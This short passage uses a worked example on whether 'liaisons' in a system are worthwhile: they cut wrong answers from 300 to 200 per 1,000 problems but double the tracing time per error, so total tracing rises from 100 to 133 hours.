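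A designer needs to know both the error rate and the time it takes to trace each error to decide whether liaisons are worthwhile. Suppose that in 1,000 problems liaisons reduce the number of wrong answers from 300 to 200, but increase the time it takes to trace each one from 20 minutes to 40. Tracing all the errors would then take 133 hours instead of 100.
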